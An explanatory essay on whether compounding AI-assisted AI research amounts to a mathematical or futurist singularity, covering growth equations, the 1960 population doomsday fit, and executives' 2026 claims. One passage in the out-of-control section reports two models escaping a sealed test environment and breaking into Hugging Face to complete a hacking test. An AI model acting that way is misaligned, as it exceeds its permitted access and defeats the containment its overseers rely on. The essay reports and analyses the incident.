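# Does compounding AI research progress amount to a singularity?

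## Compounding growth and what mathematicians call a singularity

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the research that produces better AI systems, and some leaders of AI companies call the resulting compounding progress "the singularity". Mathematicians use the word more narrowly. A finite-time singularity is a date by which a quantity in a model exceeds every finite value. Does compounding AI research lead towards such a date, or only to very fast growth?

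Researchers call the underlying process recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI systems do some or all of the work of building better AI systems. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) lists some early examples. AI has found better optimisation algorithms for training neural networks, designed a more efficient way to multiply matrices, written code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them. People disagree about how far this can go, partly because they read the evidence differently and partly because they use "compounding" for at least three different things, only one of which can produce a singularity.

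### Three things people call compounding

The simplest kind of compounding growth is exponential growth, in which the percentage gain is constant. A deposit of $100 at 5 percent annual interest becomes $105 after one year and $110.25 after two, because the second year's interest accrues on the first year's interest as well. The doubling time is also constant, at about 14 years, whether the balance is $100 or $100 million. An exponential gets very large, but it is still finite on any given date.

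People also talk of compounding when several things grow at once and their effects multiply. Forecasts of AI progress often work this way. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the growth of "effective compute", which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. Each year hardware delivers about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get about 3 times as much out of each unit. Together these multiply effective compute by 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which the report conservatively rounds down to 10. If that rate held for a decade, effective compute would grow 10-billion-fold.

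Errors in the estimates compound along with the gains. The report also cites an estimate of 6 rather than 3 for algorithms, which would make the yearly factor 22.5 and the total after a decade over 3,000 times larger. Growth is exponential at either rate, because multiplying any number of steady exponentials produces a steeper exponential. At tenfold a year, effective compute doubles about every 3.6 months, and that doubling time stays constant.

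What could change the kind of growth is feedback strong enough to raise the percentage rate itself. Suppose the bank pays 5 percent on a balance of $100, 10 percent on $200 and 20 percent on $400, with the rate always in proportion to the balance and the interest credited continuously. The first doubling takes ten years, the next takes five, the next two and a half. The intervals add up to 20 years, and before year 20 is out the balance has passed every finite sum. (The bank has failed by then, a point that will matter later.)

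The loop that Genewein and colleagues describe for AI has this general shape. AI speeds up AI research, and the research yields AI systems that are faster, more capable and more numerous, which speed up the research again. Such a loop does not necessarily make growth faster than exponential. Ordinary interest is a feedback loop too, since a larger balance earns more dollars, but the balance grows only exponentially. For faster growth, the loop has to raise the *percentage* rate, and it may not if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

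### The power-law equation

A single equation covers all these possibilities:

dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is AI capability or efficiency, dA/dt is how fast A is rising at a given moment, k is a constant that sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. (Ord writes this exponent as r, which other authors use for a related but different quantity, the returns to research.) Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), which shows how growth changes as A rises.

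If p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A rises. A keeps growing, possibly quickly, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. With p = 1/2, A grows roughly as the square of time, and with p = 0 it grows in a straight line. If p equals 1, the percentage rate is constant at k and growth is exponential. If p is above 1, the percentage rate rises as A rises. Growth is then hyperbolic, and A reaches infinity at a finite date.

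Why must there be a date? Ord gives the argument as a sum of waiting times. When A is rising at speed kA^p, a small further rise dA takes a time of dA/(kA^p). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ all the way to infinity gives the integral of 1/(kA^p). For p of 1 or less the sum grows without limit, so A never gets there. For p above 1 the later steps go by so quickly that the sum is finite, and it comes to A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k). Now write g for the starting growth rate, kA₀^(p−1), and the expression shrinks to

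t* = 1/((p−1)g)

where t* is the time from the start to the singularity. The whole path up to that point is A(t) = A₀(1 − t/t*)^(−1/(p−1)).

Suppose a quantity initially grows at a rate that would double it every year. In continuous terms, g is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. The table shows the quantity as a multiple of its starting size for three values of p.

| Years elapsed | p = 0.8 | p = 1 | p = 1.2 |
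|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 8 | 15 |
| 5 | 14 | 32 | 370 |
| 7 | 30 | 128 | 44 million |
| 7.2 | 32 | about 150 | infinite |

After one year, the exponential and the hyperbola are about 5 percent apart. Nobody measures AI progress that precisely; published estimates of the yearly gain from algorithms alone differ by a factor of two. After three years, the curves differ by nearly a factor of two, which careful measurement might detect, but by then over 40 percent of the time to the hyperbola's singularity has passed. So a record that looks exponential over a short period is weak evidence both that p is exactly 1 and that a singularity is coming.

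The p = 1.2 column also shows that even mild feedback can produce a singularity. Each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by only 15 percent, so the next doubling takes 13 percent less time. The first takes about 11 months, the second just under 10, and the third eight and a half. Because the intervals keep shrinking by the same proportion, infinitely many doublings fit into 7.2 years.

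The date of the singularity is very sensitive to p. From the same starting point, the singularity is 2.9 years away if p = 1.5, 14 years away if p = 1.1 and 29 years away if p = 1.05. A researcher who knew only that p was between 0.9 and 1.2 could not tell whether the singularity was seven years away or would never happen.

Ord notes that economists call the exponential case a knife-edge, since p would have to equal 1 exactly. But a singularity is the natural result of any feedback slightly stronger than exponential only if the true relationship is a power law. Some other equations give growth that outruns every exponential yet stays finite at every date.

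### The population singularity of 1960

The best-known attempt to fit such a curve to real data is *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science*. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) calculated that on this date, which has just arrived, the human population would become infinite if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois, and they began from a complaint about standard population models. Those models assume that crowding slows growth. More animals compete for the same food, the growth rate falls, and the population levels off in an S-shaped curve, which fits fruit flies in milk bottles rather well. Von Foerster and colleagues argued that humans might be different because they communicate. People can form coalitions, in effect playing as a team against nature, and a larger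 team may play better. So they let the percentage growth rate rise with the number of people, N, in proportion to N^(1/k). (Their k is not the k of the equation above.)

They then collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve by least squares, the method that makes the squared errors as small as possible in total. The result was

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

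where t is the calendar year. The typical deviation of the data from the curve was about 7 percent, which is impressive for a formula with three fitted numbers covering a hundred generations. In the terms of the power-law equation, the fit gives p of about 2, so that each doubling of the population also doubled its percentage growth rate. The expression for t* agrees with the published date. The curve has population growing at 1.48 percent a year in 1960, and 1/(1.01 × 0.0148) is 67 years.

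The exact day should be taken less seriously. The 0.87 in the predicted date does correspond to mid-November, but the paper gives an error of plus or minus 5.5 years, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who calls the choice of day a joke and points to that error range in the paper's equations.

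The formula gives 2.8 billion people for 1960, when the actual number was roughly 3 billion. It gives 47 billion for the start of 2023. The population that year was 8.06 billion, according to the World Bank data in Yakovenko (2025), *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, restated the curve as doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016, and six months by the end of 2025. The real population has not doubled twice since 1960, and it was a little over 8 billion on 13 November 2026.

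Estimates of when growth left the hyperbolic curve range from the early 1960s to after 2000, mostly because people look at different quantities. Growth stays on a hyperbola only if its percentage rate keeps rising. Shendruk notes that this rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the article came out, and *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search* (2018) describes it as declining since the 1970s. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) accordingly puts the start of the divergence within a few years of 1960.

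The change took much longer to appear in the total population. The historian Alan MacEachern, in Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), writes that the forecasts looked remarkably accurate until about 1993, when the population began to fall behind. Yakovenko places the departure after 2000, but this seems to be a judgement about the broad shape of three centuries of data, since his fitted hyperbola already overshoots in 1960, giving 3.5 billion. I think the lag is the useful finding, because a forecast of the total kept succeeding for two decades or more after the mechanism behind it had begun to weaken.

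The cause was a fall in births. The curve was based on the assumption that a larger and more capable population would keep turning its gains into still more people. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children, which they did. The birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level, according to MacEachern. In the 1960 article, von Foerster and colleagues had proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half and the average family to just over two children. They expected it to be extraordinarily difficult to establish. Birth rates halved anyway, without famine or lack of room forcing the change.

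Later fits also make the singular date look less certain. Yakovenko finds that a single hyperbola does not describe all of recorded history. Growth was roughly exponential until about 3000 BCE, then accelerated slowly until about 1700, on a path that pointed to a singularity in 3130. Around the start of the Industrial Revolution it switched to a much faster path, which pointed to 2030. Johansen and Sornette used data up to 2000 in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* and got 2052, plus or minus 10 years, which is well outside the range in the 1960 article. The error range on a singular date reflects the scatter of the data around the chosen curve, but not the chance that the curve is wrong or that the process will change.

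### Where a singular model has to fail

Anyone could tell before 2026 that the formula would break down. From about the middle of 2025, it has the population doubling in less than nine months, which is shorter than a human pregnancy. About 11 hours before the predicted population becomes infinite, the formula puts one person on every square metre of land. Von Foerster and colleagues knew this, and wrote of their great-great-grandchildren that "They will be squeezed to death." *A Compact Mathematical Model* reads the article as a claim that the centuries-old pattern of growth was about to end, and on that reading the article was right.

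Physicists treat singularities in much the same way. When a model of a physical system gives an infinite value, they take it as a sign that something the model leaves out must become dominant before that point. Ord recommends this attitude towards models of AI progress, and doubts that anyone working on them expects a real quantity to become infinite. Johansen and Sornette likewise interpret their singular date as marking a transition to qualitatively new behaviour.

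The model must therefore fail by the singular date, but we can't infer from that date what will replace the old pattern. Yakovenko replaces the infinity with a population peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, but the timing is largely an assumption, because the substitute formula is symmetrical about the singular date.

We also can't infer from the singularity date how high the quantity will get before it falls behind the curve. The population case could mislead here, because population fell behind its curve before doubling from its 1960 level. A hyperbola can hold through much more growth than that, even if it holds only briefly. In the table above, the p = 1.2 path that breaks down after seven years has grown 44-million-fold by then, which would take the exponential 25 years. Ord says that, in general, hyperbolic growth will probably stop being a good description sooner than exponential growth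 would, though not necessarily at a lower level. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S-shape well before the singularity, but say the point at which this happens is unknown for AI research.

They also say that only hyperbolic growth leads to an actual singularity, but that people now commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it), including one that is only exponential. Ord shows that the first claim isn't strictly true, since a few equations outside the power-law family reach infinity without tracing a hyperbola, but the two uses of the word are still distinct. Effective compute growing tenfold a year would never reach a mathematical singularity, however long the trend lasted, though a few years of it might be enough for a singularity in the looser sense.

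## What futurists mean by the singularity, and the claim that it has begun

The looser use of "singularity" is older than today's AI companies. Over half a century, writers used the word, or the idea behind it, for a break in human history, an explosion of machine intelligence, a limit on prediction and a merger of people with machines. None of these requires any quantity to reach infinity, but each would need different evidence to show that it has begun. Whether the singularity has begun therefore depends on which one is meant, and the company leaders who say it has begun rarely specify.

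### A break in history

The oldest known version of the idea is a second-hand account in Stanislaw Ulam's 1958 tribute to his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, who had died the year before. Ulam recalled a conversation with him about how technology was accelerating and changing human life. Ulam wrote that the trend seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue".

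Both men were mathematicians, and "essential singularity" is a technical term in their field. The function 1/x has a pole at zero, where its size grows to infinity, and the population curve of von Foerster and colleagues grows in much the same way. Arbitrarily close to an essential singularity, by contrast, a function takes almost every possible value, so it approaches no limit, not even infinity. Ulam may only have meant "fundamental", but the technical sense fits his sentence, which describes the end of a familiar pattern and doesn't mention anything becoming infinite.

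People could recognise von Neumann's singularity only by its effects. Technology would have to end the familiar forms of work, government, family life or war. Exponential growth could cause this, but so could a single sufficiently disruptive invention.

### An intelligence explosion

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism that could lead to a singularity. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he defined such a machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, this machine could design better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth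 century.

The ability to design a better machine doesn't guarantee an explosion, though. Suppose the first machine designs a successor twice as capable as itself, the successor manages a gain of 50 percent, the next 25 percent, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine improves on its designer, yet none is ever five times as capable as the first. Good's argument depends on the gains not shrinking like this. If each generation were 50 percent better than the last and took equally long to build, ten generations would multiply capability by about 58. That is ordinary exponential growth, and it would be enough to leave people far behind.

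Two observations would confirm Good's version. One is a machine that beats the best human at every intellectual activity, including AI research. The other is a series of successors, each built mostly by the one before, with gains that don't fade away.

### A limit on prediction

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was more interested in what people could know about such a future. In a 1983 magazine piece, he compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* spread the idea widely. He argued that novelists can't write convincing characters much smarter than any human, because humans can't express such a mind's thoughts. Forecasters have the same difficulty with a world run by such minds. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence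 arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

This version is hard to test, because forecasts fail all the time. A failed forecast is evidence for Vinge only if people could once forecast that subject and no longer can because something smarter than they are is now at work. His singularity also doesn't require any quantity to become infinite. Meteorologists can't predict whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now, even though nothing in the atmosphere becomes infinite.

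### A merger with machines

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil set the best-known date for the singularity. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he predicted human-level AI around 2029 and a merger of humans and computers around 2045 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). The economist John Quiggin, in a review republished as *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), describes the predicted event as an almost instantaneous change in what it means to be human, with AI and biotechnology re-engineering bodies and minds. The evidence for it would be people made enormously smarter by joining their brains to machines.

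*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name "singularity" to the point at which a mathematical function breaks down, usually because it grows towards infinity. But the book also quotes Kurzweil's prediction that merging with AI will "multiply our effective intelligence a billion fold" by 2045. A billionfold increase is about 30 doublings, or one every 16 months over the 40 years from his 2005 book to 2045, which ordinary exponential growth can produce. Kurzweil's growth equation also stays finite at every date.

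The four ideas don't combine well. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil extends present trends past the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Vinge held that nobody can forecast beyond that point, and Good expected progress to accelerate suddenly when it came. Someone who believes one of these three views has some reason to doubt the other two.

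### The case that it has begun

The fullest statement of the case is *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." His main evidence was that AI had begun to speed up research. Scientists were telling OpenAI that AI had made them two or three times as productive, and researchers could use the same tools to improve AI itself. If they could do a decade's research in a year or a month, he argued, the rate of progress would obviously be different. Altman also described two physical feedback loops. Money from AI pays for more data centres, which run more AI, and robots may soon build other robots, chip factories and data centres.

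Altman wrote that scientists' use of AI to build better AI "isn't the same thing as an AI system completely autonomously updating its own code", and called it "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He also expected the change to feel undramatic. People would marvel at each new ability, get used to it and then demand the next. In Kahn (2025), *Past the event horizon?*, the journalist Jeremy Kahn took the word "gentle" in Altman's title to mean that Altman was siding with those who expect a slowish takeoff.

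Altman put it more bluntly a year later. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he told the *Relentless* podcast in an episode released on 25 July 2026, adding, "This is the moment." According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said that he and his colleagues used to talk about this moment over lunch, though not very seriously. Yet he also called the process "one crazy exponential" with no single tipping point, which is consistent with his earlier remark only if the "moment" lasts for years.

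Other leaders have made similar claims. Elon Musk had been saying so since January, and in late July he wrote, "AI is already superhuman at many things. We are in the Singularity." Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), which quotes him, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "the AI exponential". Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the singularity's start to 1 January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, placing humanity in the "foothills of the singularity" at a company conference in May 2026.

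The most considered version of the claim after Altman's came from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in a speech to the annual meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Bangkok on 17 October. In the text he published in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) wrote that people could quibble over details but that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". He argued that AI had begun to work at the frontier of human science, sometimes on its own. According to a profile on the Chinese news site Phoenix, 凤凰网's *从记者到千亿富豪* (2026), he told his audience of economists that one human scientist might lead hundreds or thousands of AI scientists, and that a world that now has about ten million researchers might have a billion virtual ones. That would be a hundredfold increase, provided that the virtual researchers are about as good as the human ones.

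Events since then have strengthened Clark's argument. Bauschard (2026), in *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, lists results from six days in late November. A mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI published rival proofs of a 47-year-old conjecture in complexity theory within five hours of each other. A physicist at Stanford posted a proposal for quantum gravity after months of work with an OpenAI model. A historian used the same model to identify the likely artist of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes.

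The strongest case that the singularity has begun treats it as a period. The period begins when AI starts to contribute seriously to discovery, including the discovery of better AI, and ends somewhere nobody can foresee. By this definition, the singularity could have begun even though superintelligence hasn't arrived, just as the Industrial Revolution had begun by 1770 even though there were no railways.

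### "On the eve"

Less than five months after he had said "in the singularity", Altman described it as still to come. "We are on the eve of the singularity," he said in an interview with the investment firm a16z. An edited Chinese translation, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：我们正处在奇点前夜* (2026), keeps that sentence in English, and a second one, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), dates the broadcast to 6 December. In the first translation, he also says that time has felt odd while living through the singularity so far.

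Some of Altman's remarks can be read as consistent. A traveller falling into a black hole crosses the event horizon before reaching the singularity, so we could have been past the horizon in 2025 and on the eve of the singularity in 2026. The July remark doesn't fit this reading. The simplest explanation is that he uses "singularity" loosely, for a period without a clear beginning or end.

However, the metaphor also implies that we can't turn back, since nothing that has crossed an event horizon can, and Altman doesn't seem to believe that. In the a16z interview he argued for shared limits on how fast AI develops and how far it goes, and said he was not very confident humans would be all right if companies pressed the button for full recursive self-improvement. Both remarks make sense only if nobody has pressed that button yet and people can still decide not to.

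Altman's description of growth raises a different problem, which is that it makes no date special. In the 2025 essay he described progress as a long exponential that "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards". An exponential does look like this from every point, because shifting it by a year gives the same curve at a different scale. The view was just as steep in 1990 or 2010. A hyperbola does have a special date, but Altman has never said that progress follows one, so the shape of the curve he describes can't be what put the world "in the singularity" in July 2026.

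### Holding the claim to the definitions

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, complains that none of the executives has defined the word and that, as far as he knows, only he has asked them to. Reporters had to supply their own definitions, and they chose different ones. ABC News defines the singularity as a threshold at which technology can improve itself, while Quiroz-Gutierrez defines it as AI that surpasses humans; the first could happen without the second. The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* defines it as people no longer being able to keep up with how quickly AI improves itself, and Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, as AI driving change faster than humans can keep up.

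Marcus then considers several definitions and finds that the world meets none of them. He is right about Good's, which requires a machine that surpasses people at *all* intellectual activities. Musk claims only that AI is superhuman at many, and pocket calculators have been superhuman at arithmetic since the 1970s. Marcus also lists ten things that an AI as good as the best humans should be able to do, taken from a bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage, and counts at most two that current systems can do. He made that count soon after the July podcast, before the autumn's proofs, so it may be out of date, but nobody who says the singularity has begun claims that AI can do all ten.

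Good's second requirement, a series of machines each designed by the one before, has not been met either. Anthropic says Claude helps build more powerful AI and could soon automate nearly all of the company's research and engineering. But people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure, as Axios reported in August.

Von Neumann's version, in which human affairs as we know them can't continue, fails more plainly. Altman himself comes close to denying it when he says that in the most important ways the 2030s may not be wildly different, and that people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Marcus adds that some employers who boasted of replacing staff with AI have quietly hired people again. Axios argues that even if an intelligence explosion took place inside the laboratories, daily life could take far longer to change, because companies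 would still have to redesign their work and governments would have to build expertise.

Kurzweil predicts that his version of the singularity is still 19 years away. Nobody has yet merged with a machine to become vastly more intelligent, and Marcus thinks brain–computer interfaces may need decades or even centuries to do what Kurzweil imagines.

The executives have some evidence only for Vinge's version. According to 凤凰网, Altman told a16z that people in 2000 could predict 2020 fairly accurately, and people in 2020 could roughly predict 2025, but that he can't now say with confidence what will happen in 2029. He also said it would be hard to find an expert in AI or mathematics who had foreseen at the start of 2026 what models would be doing in mathematics by the end of the year. If he is right, AI has shortened the period over which experts can forecast from two decades to less than three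 years.

Marcus doubts that we have lost the ability to see ahead, and there are two reasons to side with him. People who made forecasts in 2000 did not do very well on 2020, and few saw the pandemic coming. More importantly, Vinge placed the limit at the arrival of minds greater than ours, whereas today's unpredictability comes from a technology improving faster than its makers expect. Altman seems to agree that the limit still lies ahead. According to 凤凰网, he suggested that society will want to cap how much smarter than people models become, so that people can still understand what is happening and make reliable predictions, which would in effect mean stopping short of Vinge's singularity.

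None of this evidence bears on the mathematical sense of "singularity", which is a date in a model, not a period anyone could be "in". The closest meaningful claim would be that AI capability is on a curve with a growth exponent above 1, and no executive has said that.

### Is AI out of control?

Encyclopaedias and the press often use another definition, in which technology accelerates beyond human control. This definition got attention in July because of an accident that OpenAI disclosed a few days before the podcast. During a test of their hacking ability, two of its models escaped from a sealed environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, apparently to find material that would help them complete the test.

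Marcus replies that a person at OpenAI launched the test, that the company's usual safeguards were not running, and that a physical firewall would have prevented the break-in. Brian Jackson of the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that escaping is only half of what he means by the singularity. The other half is an AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". The models were pursuing a task people had given them, and OpenAI was able to shut them down.

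Marcus considers the matter settled because, he says, "We can still perfectly well shut this stuff off if we want to." That is true of any one system but less clearly true of AI development as a whole, and Marcus himself says greed is the main reason nobody shuts it off. A company that slows down alone may fall behind, which is presumably why Altman wants limits that the companies share. People could still stop if they acted together, but this is a weaker form of control than they had over a single model in a test.

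### Frozen models and the missing ladder

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter make a more technical objection in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (University of Sydney, 2026). They take two criteria from Vinge, repeated self-improvement and greater-than-human intelligence, and argue that current systems meet neither.

Riemer and Peter argue that a language model can't improve itself while it runs, because its weights, the billions of internal numbers set during training, are fixed afterwards. The models that broke into Hugging Face were therefore unchanged by the experience. Making a model smarter takes another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of specialised chips and people to start it. Riemer and Peter accept that AI helps with parts of this, for instance by generating training data or writing the software around the model, but every improvement still happens within a process that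 people started.

The part of this about frozen weights is correct but doesn't matter much. Good's machine only had to design a better machine, which would then design the next. It didn't have to rewrite itself. Suppose a future model with frozen weights planned and ran the whole training of its successor, and the successor did the same. The series would have all the feedback that an intelligence explosion requires, even though no individual model learned anything after training. Frozen weights do affect the time between generations, since each new generation has to wait for a training run.

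Some systems also rewrite part of themselves already. In 2025 Kahn described one called the Darwin Gödel Machine, developed by Jeff Clune and a team at the Tokyo company Sakana AI. It is a coding agent, a language model with added software that lets it write and test programs. The agent takes a coding test, studies its performance logs, then proposes and makes a single change to its own software. The new version then takes the test. The system archives working versions even if they score worse than the versions they came from, and the agent can go back to any of them, which helps it out of dead ends. After 80 generations, its score on one test had risen from 20 to 50 percent. On another, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent, compared with 16 percent for the best human-written agent.

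This is a genuine loop because the skill being improved is also the one used to make the improvements. But it's limited, since the researchers chose the test and the changes were to the software, not the underlying model's weights. It therefore counters the claim that AI can't improve itself at all, without contradicting Riemer and Peter's description of the models.

The more important part of their objection concerns the role of people in the loop. Whether people still have to begin and steer each round is a factual question, and the answer can change from year to year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the former Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, sees only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement. According to The Week, he also thinks the lack of continual learning is a real weakness. He compares working with current AI to having a brilliant, very well-educated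 recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job".

Riemer and Peter's second argument is that the word "surpass" makes no sense here. Human intelligence belongs to a living body with needs, and an AI model has none. AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is very bad at others that any child can do. They conclude that no single scale can rank both, so asking which is more intelligent "does not compute".

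The observation is sound, but the conclusion doesn't follow. If one runner beats another at every distance from 100 metres to the marathon, we can say who is faster without a single scale of running ability. Good's definition works the same way, because his machine surpasses people at each intellectual activity taken separately. If AI is hopeless at some things that children can do, then by that definition it hasn't surpassed us. The lack of a single scale is a bigger problem for the mathematicians' growth equation, which uses only one number, A. Anyone who claims that AI capability is growing hyperbolically has to choose a measure first, and different measures may give different curves.

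### What crossing a horizon would feel like

The executives' best answer to "nothing has changed" comes from Bostrom, who doesn't say that the singularity has arrived. He told Business Insider that it may be impossible to know exactly when we cross into it. He compared this to falling into a black hole, where a person who crosses the event horizon is cut off forever from the rest of the universe, yet from their point of view "everything still seems the same as before".

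If the claim is that a process has become unstoppable but hasn't yet run its course, the fact that people still commute and swim in lakes is weak evidence against it. Quiroz-Gutierrez similarly uses the Hugging Face break-in to illustrate how hard a singularity might be to recognise.

Bostrom's analogy shows that we could cross the horizon without noticing, but the lack of any noticeable change isn't evidence that we have. Physicists have a theory that lets them calculate the radius of a black hole's horizon from its mass. There is no comparable theory for AI, and the essay in which Altman placed us "past the event horizon" doesn't offer a calculation. To show that the claim is true, someone would have to specify what makes the process irreversible and then look for evidence of it.

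### Words and facts

The two sides agree more than their headlines suggest, since both describe AI that does part of the work of improving AI, under human direction. Altman called the research loop larval in 2025, and in December 2026 he spoke of full recursive self-improvement as something companies could still decline to start. Riemer and Peter say that people begin every training run. Bostrom speaks of first stirrings, and Marcus considers Hassabis's "foothills" the safer description. Whether to call this the singularity, or the beginning of it, is a disagreement about a word, as is whether a model improves "itself" when it helps to train a different model.

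The position of Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, is less clear. The Week reports that he dismissed talk of the singularity and of AI becoming conscious as speculative and "made up". None of the four definitions involves consciousness, since Good's machine only has to perform better than people. Huang's complaint is fair, and close to Marcus's, if he meant that people use the word "singularity" loosely. But if he meant that machines will never surpass people at AI research, he would need to argue for that prediction.

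Other disagreements are about facts, and time will settle some of them. Marcus thinks superintelligence will most likely not come this decade, and doubts there will ever be a single moment that later generations call the singularity. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029, and Vinge would have been surprised by anything later than 2030. Another factual question is whether AI systems must be able to learn continually on the job, as people do, before they can take over research.

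The disagreement that matters most for compounding is over how the research loop affects the rate of progress. The executives and their supporters mostly offer a list of impressive achievements as evidence. These achievements show how far AI capability has advanced, but they are weak evidence that its percentage growth rate is rising, because an AI industry that improved at a constant rate would also eventually have had a week like the one in late November.

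## The case that automated AI research could grow towards a true singularity

Researchers have built several models in which automated AI research grows hyperbolically towards a finite date. Such models can show what would have to be true for AI's percentage growth rate to rise without limit, and the oldest uses only arithmetic.

### Solomonoff's faster engineers

Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that one day computers can do the engineering as well as people can. Once the machines have doubled the speed again, they think twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and the intervals add up to

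2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years

with infinitely many doublings inside them. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls this a "speed explosion". He traces the argument to a 1985 article by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, and takes the compact version, with its halving intervals, from a 1996 essay by Yudkowsky.

The power-law equation gives a similar answer. Each doubling of speed doubles the percentage growth rate, so p is 2. A quantity that starts out doubling every two years has a growth rate g of about 0.35, and 1/((p−1)g) is then 2.9 years. The stepwise sum comes to four years because the engineers have to finish a whole doubling before they get any faster, whereas in the equation every tiny gain helps them at once. (Ord's objection to these models starts from that delay.)

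Solomonoff's own equations are less tidy, and they include money. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, let c stand for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, with 1 as its starting value. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for yearly spending on artificial researchers. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

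According to the first equation, spending adds researchers, and adds more of them per dollar as computing gets cheaper. The second makes the percentage improvement in computing per dollar proportional to the number of researchers. The constant a is 0.173, which makes a community of size 1 double x every four years, roughly the pace Solomonoff saw around him. Combining the two equations gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

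Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so this too is growth with p equal to 2. For any positive amount of spending, c reaches infinity in finite time. Solomonoff found that this takes 4.62 years if a year's spending could duplicate the whole community at starting prices. At a tenth of that spending it takes 11.11 years, and at a hundredth it takes 21.51 years, which is less than five times the original 4.62.

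He also guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines, enough to match the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. Someone who then spent $10 million a year would reach the infinity point in about 11 years.

Ord describes later work by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who noticed that a quadratic speed-up is enough, so the speed doesn't have to double with each generation of machines. If the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and the first takes two years, the later ones take a quarter of that time, then a ninth, then a sixteenth, and the total for all generations comes to about 3.3 years. With a linear speed-up, the times fall to a half, a third and a quarter of the original two years, and their sum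 grows without limit.

These calculations deal only with speed. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion and Good's intelligence explosion are logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. He then considers a case where each generation is both twice as fast as its designer and 10 percent more intelligent. Infinitely many generations then fit within four years, and speed and intelligence both pass every finite level.

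All of this depends on the generous assumption that every doubling takes the same amount of work. In Yudkowsky's version, two years of thinking produces a doubling no matter how many doublings engineers have already made. But Ord notes that keeping computing on its historical trend has taken ever more researchers and capital. A serious case for a singularity has to hold even as ideas get harder to find.

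### Replacing researchers with AI in the Jones equation

Economists have a standard way to describe that difficulty. In 1995 Charles Jones proposed an equation for the growth of technology, which Ord writes as

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The argument depends mainly on the two exponents.

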